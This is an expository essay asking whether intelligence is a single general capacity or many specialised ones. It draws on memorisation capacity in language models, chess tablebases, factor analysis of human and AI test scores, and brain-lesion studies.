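How much can a language model store? It isn't enough to count the answers it gets right. A model that correctly gives 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored the number or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measure memorisation by compression:

memorised(x) = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, model)

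Here x is a piece of training data, and H is the length in bits of its shortest description. The reference is a second model that has learned the general patterns in such data. If the reference model can compute 2¹⁰⁰, the answer has a very short description even without the model under test, so it hardly counts as memorised.

To find the most a network can store, the researchers trained small networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. As the amount of data grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

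At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest network in that set of measurements had only 6.9 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower rate, about 0.8 bits per parameter, in another family of small networks, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits for factual knowledge. But the table of ten-digit products is nearly two billion times too large for the model, so it would not fit even if the estimated capacity were wrong by a factor of ten.

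The answers to published exams would easily fit in 450 gigabytes, but the answers to arbitrary long multiplications would not. At five bits per word, that much space would hold about seven million books of 100,000 words. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also reports an estimate that a trillion parameters would be enough to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

Developers also train models on far more text than the models could store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At their rate, it has room for about one bit per 500 tokens. The networks they trained on real text memorised details until their capacity was full. After that, the networks memorised less of particular passages and began to learn reusable patterns. A shortage of memory can thus make a network rely more on computing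 its answers. The reusable patterns might still belong to many separate mechanisms.

### A table that plays perfectly

A complete table is practical in a small enough domain. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on Lichess, gives the number of legal chess positions with seven pieces as 423,836,835,667,331. The tables that let programs play these endings perfectly take up 18.4 terabytes. In one position, the winning side must play accurately for 517 moves before it can make a decisive capture.

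Two large computers took five months to generate these tables in 2018. Lichess' *Op1* explains that the programs that generate such tables begin with checkmates and other known wins and work backwards to the positions that lead to them. All the analysis happens before anyone plays a game. The tables use about 0.35 bits per position, whereas a plain record of win, draw or loss would take about 1.6. The compression relies on similar positions often having the same result, so the tables are not quite bare lists. Even compressed, they would need about forty times the estimated memory of a trillion-parameter model.

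Each extra piece makes the task much harder. Eight pieces allow about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, roughly ninety times as many as seven, and Lichess says that complete tables for them are "not on the horizon". Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* bases its estimate for chess as a whole on a check of two million randomly sampled positions.

A chess engine can play well without the table. On the best hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second, a tiny fraction of those that lie ahead in most games, and it evaluates the positions it reaches with a neural network. Unlike the tables, it can make mistakes, but it can play from the first move and is stronger than any human even on an old computer. It hardly needs the tables even in endings. In a match of 50,000 fast games posted in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, Stockfish scored 49.82%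 against a copy of itself that could use six-piece tables, which is close enough to 50% that the difference could be chance.

Retrieval is therefore not always the worse method, and a partial table can be more useful than its size suggests. In February 2026 Lichess released tables for eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path on the same file. Such positions make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. An examiner who asked only about positions from real games would greatly overestimate the share of legal eight-piece positions that the tables cover.

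### Small specialists and stored examples

Arguments from size rule out a complete table for a large domain, but not a collection of small specialist programs. The chess program Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop. Combining a chemistry program with a contracts program roughly adds their sizes, so a collection covering a hundred subjects need not be unreasonably big.

They also don't exclude a store of examples with some way of filling the gaps. Before pocket calculators, people multiplied with printed tables of logarithms, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. A table might list 0.3692 for 2.34 and 0.3711 for 2.35. Someone who needed the logarithm of 2.345 would take the value halfway between, about 0.3701, which is correct to four decimal places. With 900 entries, this method gives roughly the first three digits of the product of any two numbers,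 including ten-digit ones, but no information about the last digit.

Interpolation of this kind works when similar questions have similar answers. A lawyer who argues from the closest precedent relies on the same assumption, often successfully. Interpolation fails when a small change in the question changes the answer, as in chess, where moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw.

A language model might have stored a great many cases and answer new questions by blending the nearest ones. This is a much more realistic suspicion than that it uses a giant table. Such a model would not be a lookup table, since it does more than find an entry, but it would be closer to one than a theorem prover is. Its memory could be well within the limits that Morris and colleagues measured, so size is little evidence of whether a model works this way. Questions whose answers differ sharply from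 those of similar questions would be a better test.

### Twenty subjects and a million mixtures

Although specialists can be small, the number of possible mixtures of their subjects grows exponentially. Each of twenty subjects may or may not have a part in a given problem, so the number of combinations with at least one subject is

2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

Thirty subjects can be combined in more than a billion ways. A system with a separate specialist for every combination would have much the same problem as the lookup table. Twenty specialists that could work together would cover every combination of their subjects.

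The count exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because hardly any real problems involve twelve subjects. There are only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and an engineer could conceivably build a specialist for each of them. But two problems that involve the same subjects may need them in different orders. In one patent dispute, a chemist might need to decide whether two compounds are the same before a lawyer can say whether the patent covers both. In another, the lawyer might first need to settle what "the same" means in the patent, so that the chemist knows what to test. A system that handles many unfamiliar mixtures of subjects is therefore likely to have parts that work together.

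One can argue that whatever makes the specialists cooperate is itself a general ability. For new problems in any subject, it must divide the problem into parts, give each part to the right specialist, put the answer into a form that another specialist can use, and notice when two answers conflict. This is close to Fodor's objection to massive modularity. On this view, a collection of specialists that deals well with new mixtures has general intelligence in its coordinator, which uses the specialists as tools.

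The opposite answer is that cooperation can be very simple. When Stockfish uses endgame tables, the rule for consulting them is little more than a count of the pieces on the board. Specialist programs can also organise themselves. In Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system from the 1970s, separate programs for sounds, words and grammar posted hypotheses on a shared "blackboard". Each program responded to the kinds of hypothesis it could use, and a scheduler chose which program ran next. No part of the system could interpret speech on its own. A collection of specialists might handle law and chemistry in the same way, with its breadth coming from how the parts are arranged rather than from any one of them.

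Hearsay-II worked because its designers knew in advance which kinds of guess its programs would exchange. Lawyers and chemists have no such fixed format, and nobody can prepare one for every combination of fields. If a system can cope only with divisions of labour its makers arranged, its coordinator may be as narrow as the rule for counting chess pieces. A system has a general ability if it can work out for itself that a patent dispute depends on a question about molecules, and can do the same across many unfamiliar subjects. This is true even if the ability is spread over several parts and specialists do the rest of the work.

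## What correlated test scores show

Psychologists could not directly observe whether human ability is one thing or many, so they compared people with one another. If people who do well in one subject tend to do well in all the others, it is natural to suppose that the same ability is at work in each. Much of the traditional case for general intelligence in people rests on this inference, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI models.

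### Spearman's single factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects were positively correlated. A correlation of 0 means high marks in one subject do not tend to go with high or low marks in another, and a correlation of 1 means the two rise exactly in step. Researchers have since found positive correlations among nearly all mental tests, a pattern they call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between two such tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

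Spearman concluded that all intellectual activity has in common "one fundamental function (or groups of functions)", in the words that *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* quotes. The words in brackets left room for several mechanisms, but his model had a single quantity, g:

score on test i = wᵢ × g + eᵢ

Here g differs from person to person, and wᵢ is the test's "loading", the weight that g has in it. Everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a knack for that one subject, goes into eᵢ. The model assumes that these other influences are unrelated to g and to one another. If scores and g are all scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, the only thing that can make two tests correlate is g, and

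correlation of tests i and j = wᵢ × wⱼ

Three tests with loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 will therefore have correlations of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that g accounts for, which is 36%, 49% and 64% for these tests, or about 50% on average. Psychologists mean roughly this average when they report that g explains half the variance in a set of tests.

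Three tests cannot put the model at risk, because one can nearly always find three loadings that fit three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model makes a prediction. If r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on, then

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

Adding a fourth test with a loading of 0.9 to the example makes each of these products 0.3024. Spearman found that school marks came close to satisfying such equations, as long as he left out music, and concluded that a general factor must exist. Shalizi (2016), in the statistics textbook chapter *Factor Models*, calls this conclusion logically fallacious. The equations also failed for larger and more varied sets of tests. Two vocabulary tests, for example, usually correlate more closely than their loadings on g would predict. Psychologists responded by adding factors, and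 most now put g at the top of a hierarchy, above narrower abilities such as verbal and spatial reasoning.

### Thomson's many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, realised by 1914 that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. He tested the idea with a pack of cards and 5,220 rolls of dice.

In a simplified version of his model, the mind contains N small abilities. They vary equally from person to person, and someone who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test uses a random selection of the abilities, and a person's score is the sum of her strengths in those abilities. Suppose test a uses a share pₐ of all the abilities and test b uses a share p_b.

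1. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. If each ability has a variance of 1, the scores on test a have a variance of about pₐN, and the scores on test b have a variance of about p_bN.
2. Because the selections are random, about pₐ × p_b × N abilities are in both tests.
3. Only these shared abilities make the two scores rise and fall together, so the covariance, which is the correlation before scaling, is also pₐp_bN.
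4. Dividing the covariance by the square roots of the two variances gives the correlation:

pₐp_bN / √(pₐN × p_bN) = √pₐ × √p_b

As in Spearman's model, the correlation between two tests is the product of one number for each test, but that number is √p instead of the loading. For example, there might be 10,000 abilities and three tests that use 36%, 49% and 64% of them.

| Shares used | Abilities in both tests | Square root of the product of the variances | Correlation |
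|---|---|---|---|
| 36% and 49% | 1,764 | 4,200 | 0.42 |
| 36% and 64% | 2,304 | 4,800 | 0.48 |
| 49% and 64% | 3,136 | 5,600 | 0.56 |

A single factor with loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would produce exactly these correlations. Yet only about 11% of the abilities are in all three tests, and no ability counts for more than any other. Testing more people would not show whether the scores have one cause or thousands, because both models predict the same correlations. This is a more precise version of the examiner's difficulty with the black box.

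In Thomson's model, g can still be thought of as a person's total strength in all 10,000 abilities, because a test's correlation with that total is also √p. The total is useful for predicting how the person will do on another test, but it isn't a mechanism that helps them do it.

Any of Thomson's small abilities may contribute to a test in any subject, so they are not specialists. They are more like Minsky's agents Find and Get, which can help build a tower of blocks or find a lost book. If no two tests shared any abilities, the correlations in his model would all be zero. The positive manifold is therefore evidence against one kind of collection, in which the specialists share nothing and their strengths vary independently.

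### How strong is the case against g?

Statisticians can easily produce an apparent general factor. In the essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. He then simulated a variant of Thomson's model with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which were used in every test. One factor described 47.8% of the variance, and the results passed a standard check that one factor was enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new selections of abilities, one factor described 29% of the variance on average.

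Shalizi also argues that the evidence for g is partly circular, because psychologists accept a new intelligence test if it correlates well with the old ones and then cite those correlations as evidence for g. Selecting tests this way can't fully explain the correlations, since Spearman found them in ordinary school marks, but it probably makes g look stronger than it would in a more varied set of tasks.

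*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) is the fullest modern defence of Thomson's model, whose small abilities he called "bonds". The paper extends the model to produce several factors, as real tests require, and finds that the extended model can compete with Spearman's on equal terms, both statistically and biologically. A sequel, *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary), describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable but "radically different" as accounts of how the brain works.

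Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a bond which can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided g into parts. He also points out that the model simply assumes that some tests use more bonds than others, and that these assumed shares play the same role as Spearman's loadings. Finally, he argues that hard problems usually have steps that depend on one another, and that Thomson leaves out whatever puts the steps in order.

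Tredoux is right that Thomson's bonds are general in what they can be used for. But a mind with thousands of independent parts differs from a mind with one, even if every part can be used for every subject, and the correlations don't reveal that difference. His point about steps is a serious objection to the model as a theory of thinking, but it doesn't affect the model as a counterexample, which is all Shalizi needs it to be. Shalizi himself points out that the simple version of the model fits a single factor too well, since real intelligence tests fail the check that his simulated ones passed.

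*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of Shalizi's notes, suggests looking at the geometry of the scores to separate the models. If one factor explains everything except random noise, people's average scores over many repetitions should all fall along a single line when plotted with one axis for each test. Thomson's model does not require this. However, Spearman allowed each test its own specific ability as well as noise, and lasting differences in those abilities would also push people off the line. The test would therefore probably distinguish only the simplest version of g from Thomson's model.

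### Skills that help each other

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow an explanation in arithmetic more easily, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more new words. In a version with just two abilities, their final levels are

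x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂
x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

K₁ and K₂ are the levels each ability would reach by itself, and m is the amount of help each gets from the other. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the final levels is 2m / (1 + m²). With m = 0.2, a fairly small amount of help, the correlation is 0.38.

Thomson's model and mutualism differ on whether pure tests, each measuring only one ability, would correlate. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the positive manifold in Thomson's model is essentially a product of measurement, so pure tests would not correlate at all, although they seem to be impossible to make. Under mutualism, pure tests would still correlate, because the abilities themselves do. Mutualism also implies that the correlations should grow as children develop, since the abilities need time to affect one another.

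Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's idea but doesn't treat all the small processes alike. Tests of every kind involve "executive" processes, such as holding information in mind while ignoring distractions. Other processes are needed only for one kind of material, such as words or pictures. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but weakness in an executive process can't be offset this way.

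Suppose a student has a 90% chance of keeping the parts of a word problem in mind and, if she does, an 80% chance of understanding the language. Her chance of doing both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If her chance of keeping the parts in mind falls to 30%, her chance of doing both is at most 30%, however well she understands the language. The same weakness would hurt her performance in mental arithmetic and shape puzzles, so her scores in all three would tend to be low.

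On this theory, g is a result of the test scores and not their cause. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls such a quantity "formative". A consumer price index is another example. It can be a very useful summary of the prices of bread, rent and petrol, but a rise in the index does not make bread more expensive. If the theory is right, intelligence consists of many narrow processes served by a few shared ones, so it is neither a single process nor a set of isolated ones. This seems a sensible picture of human thinking, but the positive manifold is no better evidence for it than for its rivals.

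### Mice, apes and dogs

Researchers have also looked for g in animals. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including navigating a maze and recognizing smells, and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac cite similar reports for orangutans, dogs and deer. In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed this research and argued that there was good evidence of general intelligence in other animals, particularly rodents and primates.

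Their article appeared with 28 commentaries, and some critics objected, much as Thomson had, that positive correlations are not evidence of an ability that works across domains. In animal experiments, boldness could also produce a common factor that has little to do with learning, because a bold mouse may do better than a timid one in every task just by exploring the equipment instead of freezing in a corner.

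The dispute also involved two different questions, whether some mice do better than other mice across many tasks and whether some species do better than other species. The answers may have different explanations. Larger mammal species generally live longer than smaller ones, but larger dog breeds die younger than smaller breeds. Similarly, a factor found by comparing species might reflect brain size, while one found within a species might reflect something else. Studies of language models resemble comparisons between species, since the models differ enormously in size, age and training.

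### One factor across hundreds of models

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% typical in people.

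They suggest ordinary reasons for the stronger pattern. A model does not get tired or anxious, so it can answer hundreds of questions on each test, and its scores contain less random error. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, and none measured spatial ability. Scores for European and American history, for example, had a correlation of 0.97. But the similarity of the tests probably isn't the full explanation, since even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

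Later studies used newer models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used a few dimensions extracted from benchmark scores to predict how well models would do on other tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor on which all ten of its benchmarks loaded above 0.76. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 "configurations", each a model run at a particular level of reasoning effort. The percentages below come from somewhat different statistical methods, so small differences between them mean little.

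| Study | Systems compared | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

Some studies find more than one factor. As Zhu notes, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three across 29 models and 27 tasks, and another group found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide whether to keep another factor, so it is a mistake to read it as a count of mechanisms.

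Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, propose defining artificial general intelligence as the variance that AI systems' performances share. This matches how psychologists use g, but it makes general intelligence a property of a population. If every model but one were deleted, there would be no shared variance, even though the remaining model could do everything it could before. Gignac and Szodorai also think that current models show "achievement" more than intelligence, because so much of their test material resembles what they were trained on.

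A common factor is no evidence that a system computes its answers. If two models only look answers up, and one has stored 80% of the answers in every subject while the other has stored 40%, the first will do better in law, medicine and history alike. Scores from a large group of such models would have a very strong general factor.

### Size, release dates and "Claudiness"

Models differ in ways that would raise or lower all their scores together, however they work internally. A larger model usually has more capacity to learn every subject, and developers train most models on similar text that covers law, chemistry and chess. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score. Most of the gain in that score came below about 10 billion parameters.

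A common cause outside the system could produce a general factor among specialists that share no parts. Suppose a hundred companies each build a chess engine and a contract program with no code in common, and richer companies spend more on both. If a company's spending has a correlation of 0.8 with the quality of each program, and nothing else connects the two, the quality of its chess engine and the quality of its contract program will have a correlation of 0.64, which is higher than the typical correlation between two human mental tests. The positive manifold is evidence against separate specialists only if their strengths vary independently, and there is no good reason to expect that among AI systems.

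The passage of time has a similar effect. Shalizi's textbook chapter notes that a statistical model with one factor can produce the same averages and correlations as a mixture of two groups. For example, a sample might contain equal numbers of old and new models, with the old ones averaging 40 on every test and the new ones 60. If each group has a standard deviation of 10 on every test, and the tests are uncorrelated within each group, then every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5 in the combined sample. Anyone who did not know the release dates might attribute the correlation to a general ability.

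Zhu tried to measure how much release dates matter. They accounted for about half the variation in the models' scores on the leading factor. After he adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall. The part of the factor connected with dates still reflects a real difference, because newer models are better. The adjustment suggests that a good deal of the factor may reflect progress across the whole field.

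Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns about the same problem. The median correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73, but some cover models released years apart. One benchmark has results for GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

Epoch AI nevertheless found that its Capabilities Index predicts most individual scores well. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, its 2025 analysis of the underlying scores, found that the first dimension captured about half the variance. A second dimension was much weaker and borderline in statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with computer tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

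The analysis then describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers must work on each one separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become equally good at mathematics. That reading seems fair, and so does treating the evidence as slight, because a single underlying ability could exist alongside skills that need special practice.

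Zhu looked more directly for structure that a single score misses by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its results from the rest. For four benchmarks based on paid work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance, while three factors predicted 81%. This small improvement disappeared when he used a different family of prediction methods. A single index therefore summarizes these models well, though perhaps not completely.

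How well a single factor summarizes test scores also depends on which test-takers are compared. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty doesn't work for both. A factor that fits hundreds of language models describes how those models happen to differ, and it may not fit a machine with a different design, let alone a person.

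### What a common factor leaves out

Some researchers would rather drop the idea of a hidden factor. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) distinguish generality, the claim that a system performs well across many tasks, from realism, the claim that it does so because it possesses a real quantity of intelligence. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that a quantity called "athletic intelligence" underlies performance in all three games. Another just tries to get the best average result across the games, and can succeed whether or not athletic intelligence exists.

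This is a good argument for measuring breadth directly. But it doesn't show that there is no shared ability, since the engineer with the best average may have succeeded by giving the robot a sense of balance that it uses in every game. The proposed measure of generality rewards systems that succeed reliably up to some level of difficulty and then fail. It is the reciprocal of how widely a system's successes are spread over the difficulty scale. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11, so the measure has to be read alongside a measure of how much the system can do.

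A common factor describes differences between systems, but whether intelligence is one capacity or many is a question about the inside of a single system. Shalizi applied the same kind of analysis to ten attributes of car models, such as price, weight, length and engine power. Two factors described 83% of the variance, and the leading one was roughly size. Cars do differ in size, and size predicts a great deal about them, but it is not one of a car's parts.

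Borsboom and colleagues (2009) make a similar distinction in psychology between differences among people and the processes that unfold within one person. A theory of the differences may not apply to any individual. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but most people make more mistakes when they try to type faster than usual. Someone who had only compared typists might wrongly advise them to type faster to make fewer mistakes.

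A factor can also fail to appear when there is a single process. Suppose an engineer makes a thousand identical copies of one general reasoner and tosses a coin for each copy to decide whether it gets a chemistry textbook, then tosses again for a law textbook. The copies with the chemistry book will do better in chemistry but no better in law. Chemistry and law scores will have a correlation of about zero, even though the same process answers every question. Because that process is identical in every copy, it contributes nothing to the differences between their scores, and factor analysis uses only those differences.

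## What changes together when a mind is damaged or trained

Comparing the scores of different people or models cannot reveal a process that is identical in all of them. Researchers can look for one by changing a single system and seeing which of its abilities change. If chess, law and chemistry depend on a single capacity, weakening or strengthening it should lower or raise performance in all three. Changing a capacity used only for chess should affect only chess. Strokes and injuries weaken parts of people's brains, and teaching strengthens some of their abilities. Engineers can deliberately weaken parts of a neural network or strengthen its abilities.

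### What a pattern of losses can show

Damage can help show whether a system computes its answers or retrieves them. Suppose a child has learned that 7 × 8 is 54. If she does long multiplication, the mistake will affect every problem in which she has to multiply 7 by 8, so she will get 1,024 for 27 × 38 instead of 1,026. If she looked up each answer in a complete table of products, a wrong entry would affect only the answer to that problem.

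It is harder to establish whether there is one mechanism or several. A patient who has lost one ability and kept another doesn't settle the question, because both abilities might draw on the same mental resource in different amounts. Suppose reasoning needs 80% of that resource and conversation needs only 40%. An injury that leaves 60% will end reasoning and spare conversation, but no injury to that resource could end conversation and spare reasoning.

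Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which some patients lose ability A but keep B, while others lose B but keep A. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could repeat a short string of digits normally but could not form lasting memories of new events. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington later described a man who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but whose long-term learning was normal. Both cases would be hard to explain if memory were a single capacity.

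When every ability declines together, this shows that the abilities need something in common, but not that they all depend on one capacity. They may only share a need for something as basic as a blood supply. Similarly, a power cut stops both an accountant's computer and a lawyer's, although the power supply does neither accounting nor law.

### Losing language and keeping arithmetic

Many philosophers have thought that people reason in language. Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, provides a test. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Given a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and two pictures, the men did no better than chance at picking the matching picture.

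Arithmetic can make similar demands, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. Each of the men solved between 35 and 40 of 40 such subtractions. They also got between 43 and 52 of 64 expressions such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2) right. Someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6, and none of the men made this kind of mistake more than four times.

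One of the men, S.A., correctly answered all 36 questions from the 2, 5 and 10 times tables in 115 seconds and all 36 from the 13, 15 and 18 times tables in 508 seconds. He probably remembered many of the familiar products and worked out the others, so he seems to have kept both ways of answering.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, reported on the reasoning of two men with severe aphasia, S.A., aged 78, and G.S. In one task, the men saw one list of numbers turn into another (5, 7 might become 7, 5, 7) and had to find the rule by trying it on new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people. On puzzles that ask for the missing piece in a grid of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

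Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley, who both worked on that study, had already reached the general conclusion in *Language and thought are not the same thing*. They noted that people with almost no language left can also think about other people's thoughts, appreciate music and find their way around.

Other patients do much worse. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* used a card-sorting test, in which people must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. About 70% of the patients completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe language impairment did. Many patients whose main problem was grammar did well. The paper's view is therefore that grammar and reasoning are separable, but that reasoning probably does not survive a serious loss of word meaning.

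Kean and colleagues have a good answer to such evidence. A large stroke may destroy both language areas and neighbouring areas that do something else, so one clear case of preserved reasoning can count for more than many cases in which both abilities are lost. However, S.A. still knew what words meant when Varley's group tested him, and he matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. His case is strong evidence that adults can reason without grammar, but weaker evidence that they can reason without any part of language. These cases also do not show that a child could learn arithmetic or logic without language.

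### The multiple-demand network

Completing a double dissociation requires damage that harms reasoning but spares language. The most promising place to look is the multiple-demand network, a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain that become more active as many different tasks get harder. They respond when people remember locations, do arithmetic or read computer code. The neuroscientist John Duncan has argued that this network underlies fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying much on prior knowledge. If the brain has one widely shared capacity, this network is the leading candidate for its location.

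Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), tested the idea in 80 people with lasting brain injuries. They mapped the multiple-demand and language systems from scans of healthy people and used the maps to estimate how much of each system every injury had damaged. They compared each patient's score on puzzles with the score expected from the patient's age and ability before the injury. The patients also listed as many words as they could beginning with each of the letters F, A and S. Because this test draws partly on fluid intelligence, the researchers removed the part of the score that fluid intelligence predicted.

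| Correlation with | Change in fluid intelligence | Word-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the multiple-demand network | −0.304 | 0.171 |
| Damage to the language system | 0.043 | −0.275 |

A negative correlation means that patients with more damage tended to do worse. Only the two negative correlations were statistically significant, so the results form a double dissociation across a group of patients. But the effects are modest. Damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients had lost (the square of −0.304). The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it provides little evidence about severe language loss.

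A larger study did not confirm the result. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave 12 visual puzzles to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.67 on average, patients with left frontal damage 7.71, and patients with right frontal damage 6.49. Patients with damage elsewhere solved 8.07, which was not significantly different from the healthy group. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted the scores.

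The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cipolotti and her colleagues measured damage to the network as the percentage of an injury that fell inside it, so a tiny injury and a huge one counted equally if half of each fell inside. Woolgar's group estimated the volume of damaged network, which seems a better measure of how much a patient had lost. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans in the larger study had no damage to the network, so comparisons with them are imprecise. Still, a proposal that holds under only one measure of damage is not yet secure.

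Both groups found that damage to particular brain areas makes people worse at solving new problems, but they disagree about which areas matter. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) found further evidence for the right frontal lobe in 247 patients. The patients judged which sets of numbers shared a pattern, and whether conclusions such as "Lucy is braver than Rebecca" followed from two premises. The same right frontal network mattered for both tasks and for the visual puzzles, as one would expect if several kinds of reasoning share a process.

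Kean and colleagues, however, found signs of a division within reasoning when they scanned healthy adults. The multiple-demand network responded strongly when people searched for number rules or solved hard visual puzzles. Other frontal and parietal areas responded more to difficult "if … then" arguments than to easy ones, but the multiple-demand network did not.

Brain scans can mislead, because an area may be active in a task without being necessary for it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that healthy people's language areas respond when they make sense of pictured events, but that two people who had lost most of those areas could still understand such events. It is therefore too early to say whether deduction has a system of its own.

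A shared capacity could also lie in the links between areas. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) studied 241 patients and found that lower g went with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions and to the fibre bundles that connect regions. On this view, g depends on combining verbal, spatial and memory processes, a role close to that of the coordinator that a collection of specialists would need.

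Whatever the shared capacity is, it does not cover everything people call intelligence. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) report in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* that, in earlier studies, a loss of fluid intelligence predicted poor results on several standard laboratory tests of mental control but not on a more lifelike task. Some patients do well on the usual tests and still cannot organise a few errands in a shopping street.

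### A double dissociation without modules

The psychologist David Plaut showed that double dissociations are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than many researchers had assumed. His *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995) examined a small neural network that he and Shallice had trained to read 40 words through their meanings. Half the words were concrete, naming things people can see or touch, and half were abstract.

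In the network, connections ran from the letters towards the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units corrected a roughly right meaning to the exact one. Both sets of connections worked on every word, but the loop could help more with concrete words because they had more features of meaning than abstract ones. When Plaut damaged the connections from the letters, the network read concrete words better than abstract ones, because the loop could repair more of the errors on concrete words. When he severely damaged the loop, the network read abstract words better, because concrete words had come to rely on the loop more.

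This is a double dissociation in a network with no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. The network's parts had different roles, but those roles did not match the two kinds of words. Plaut also found that the same amount of random damage in the same place could have very different effects from one trial to the next, so a striking pattern of deficits in a single patient may be partly due to chance.

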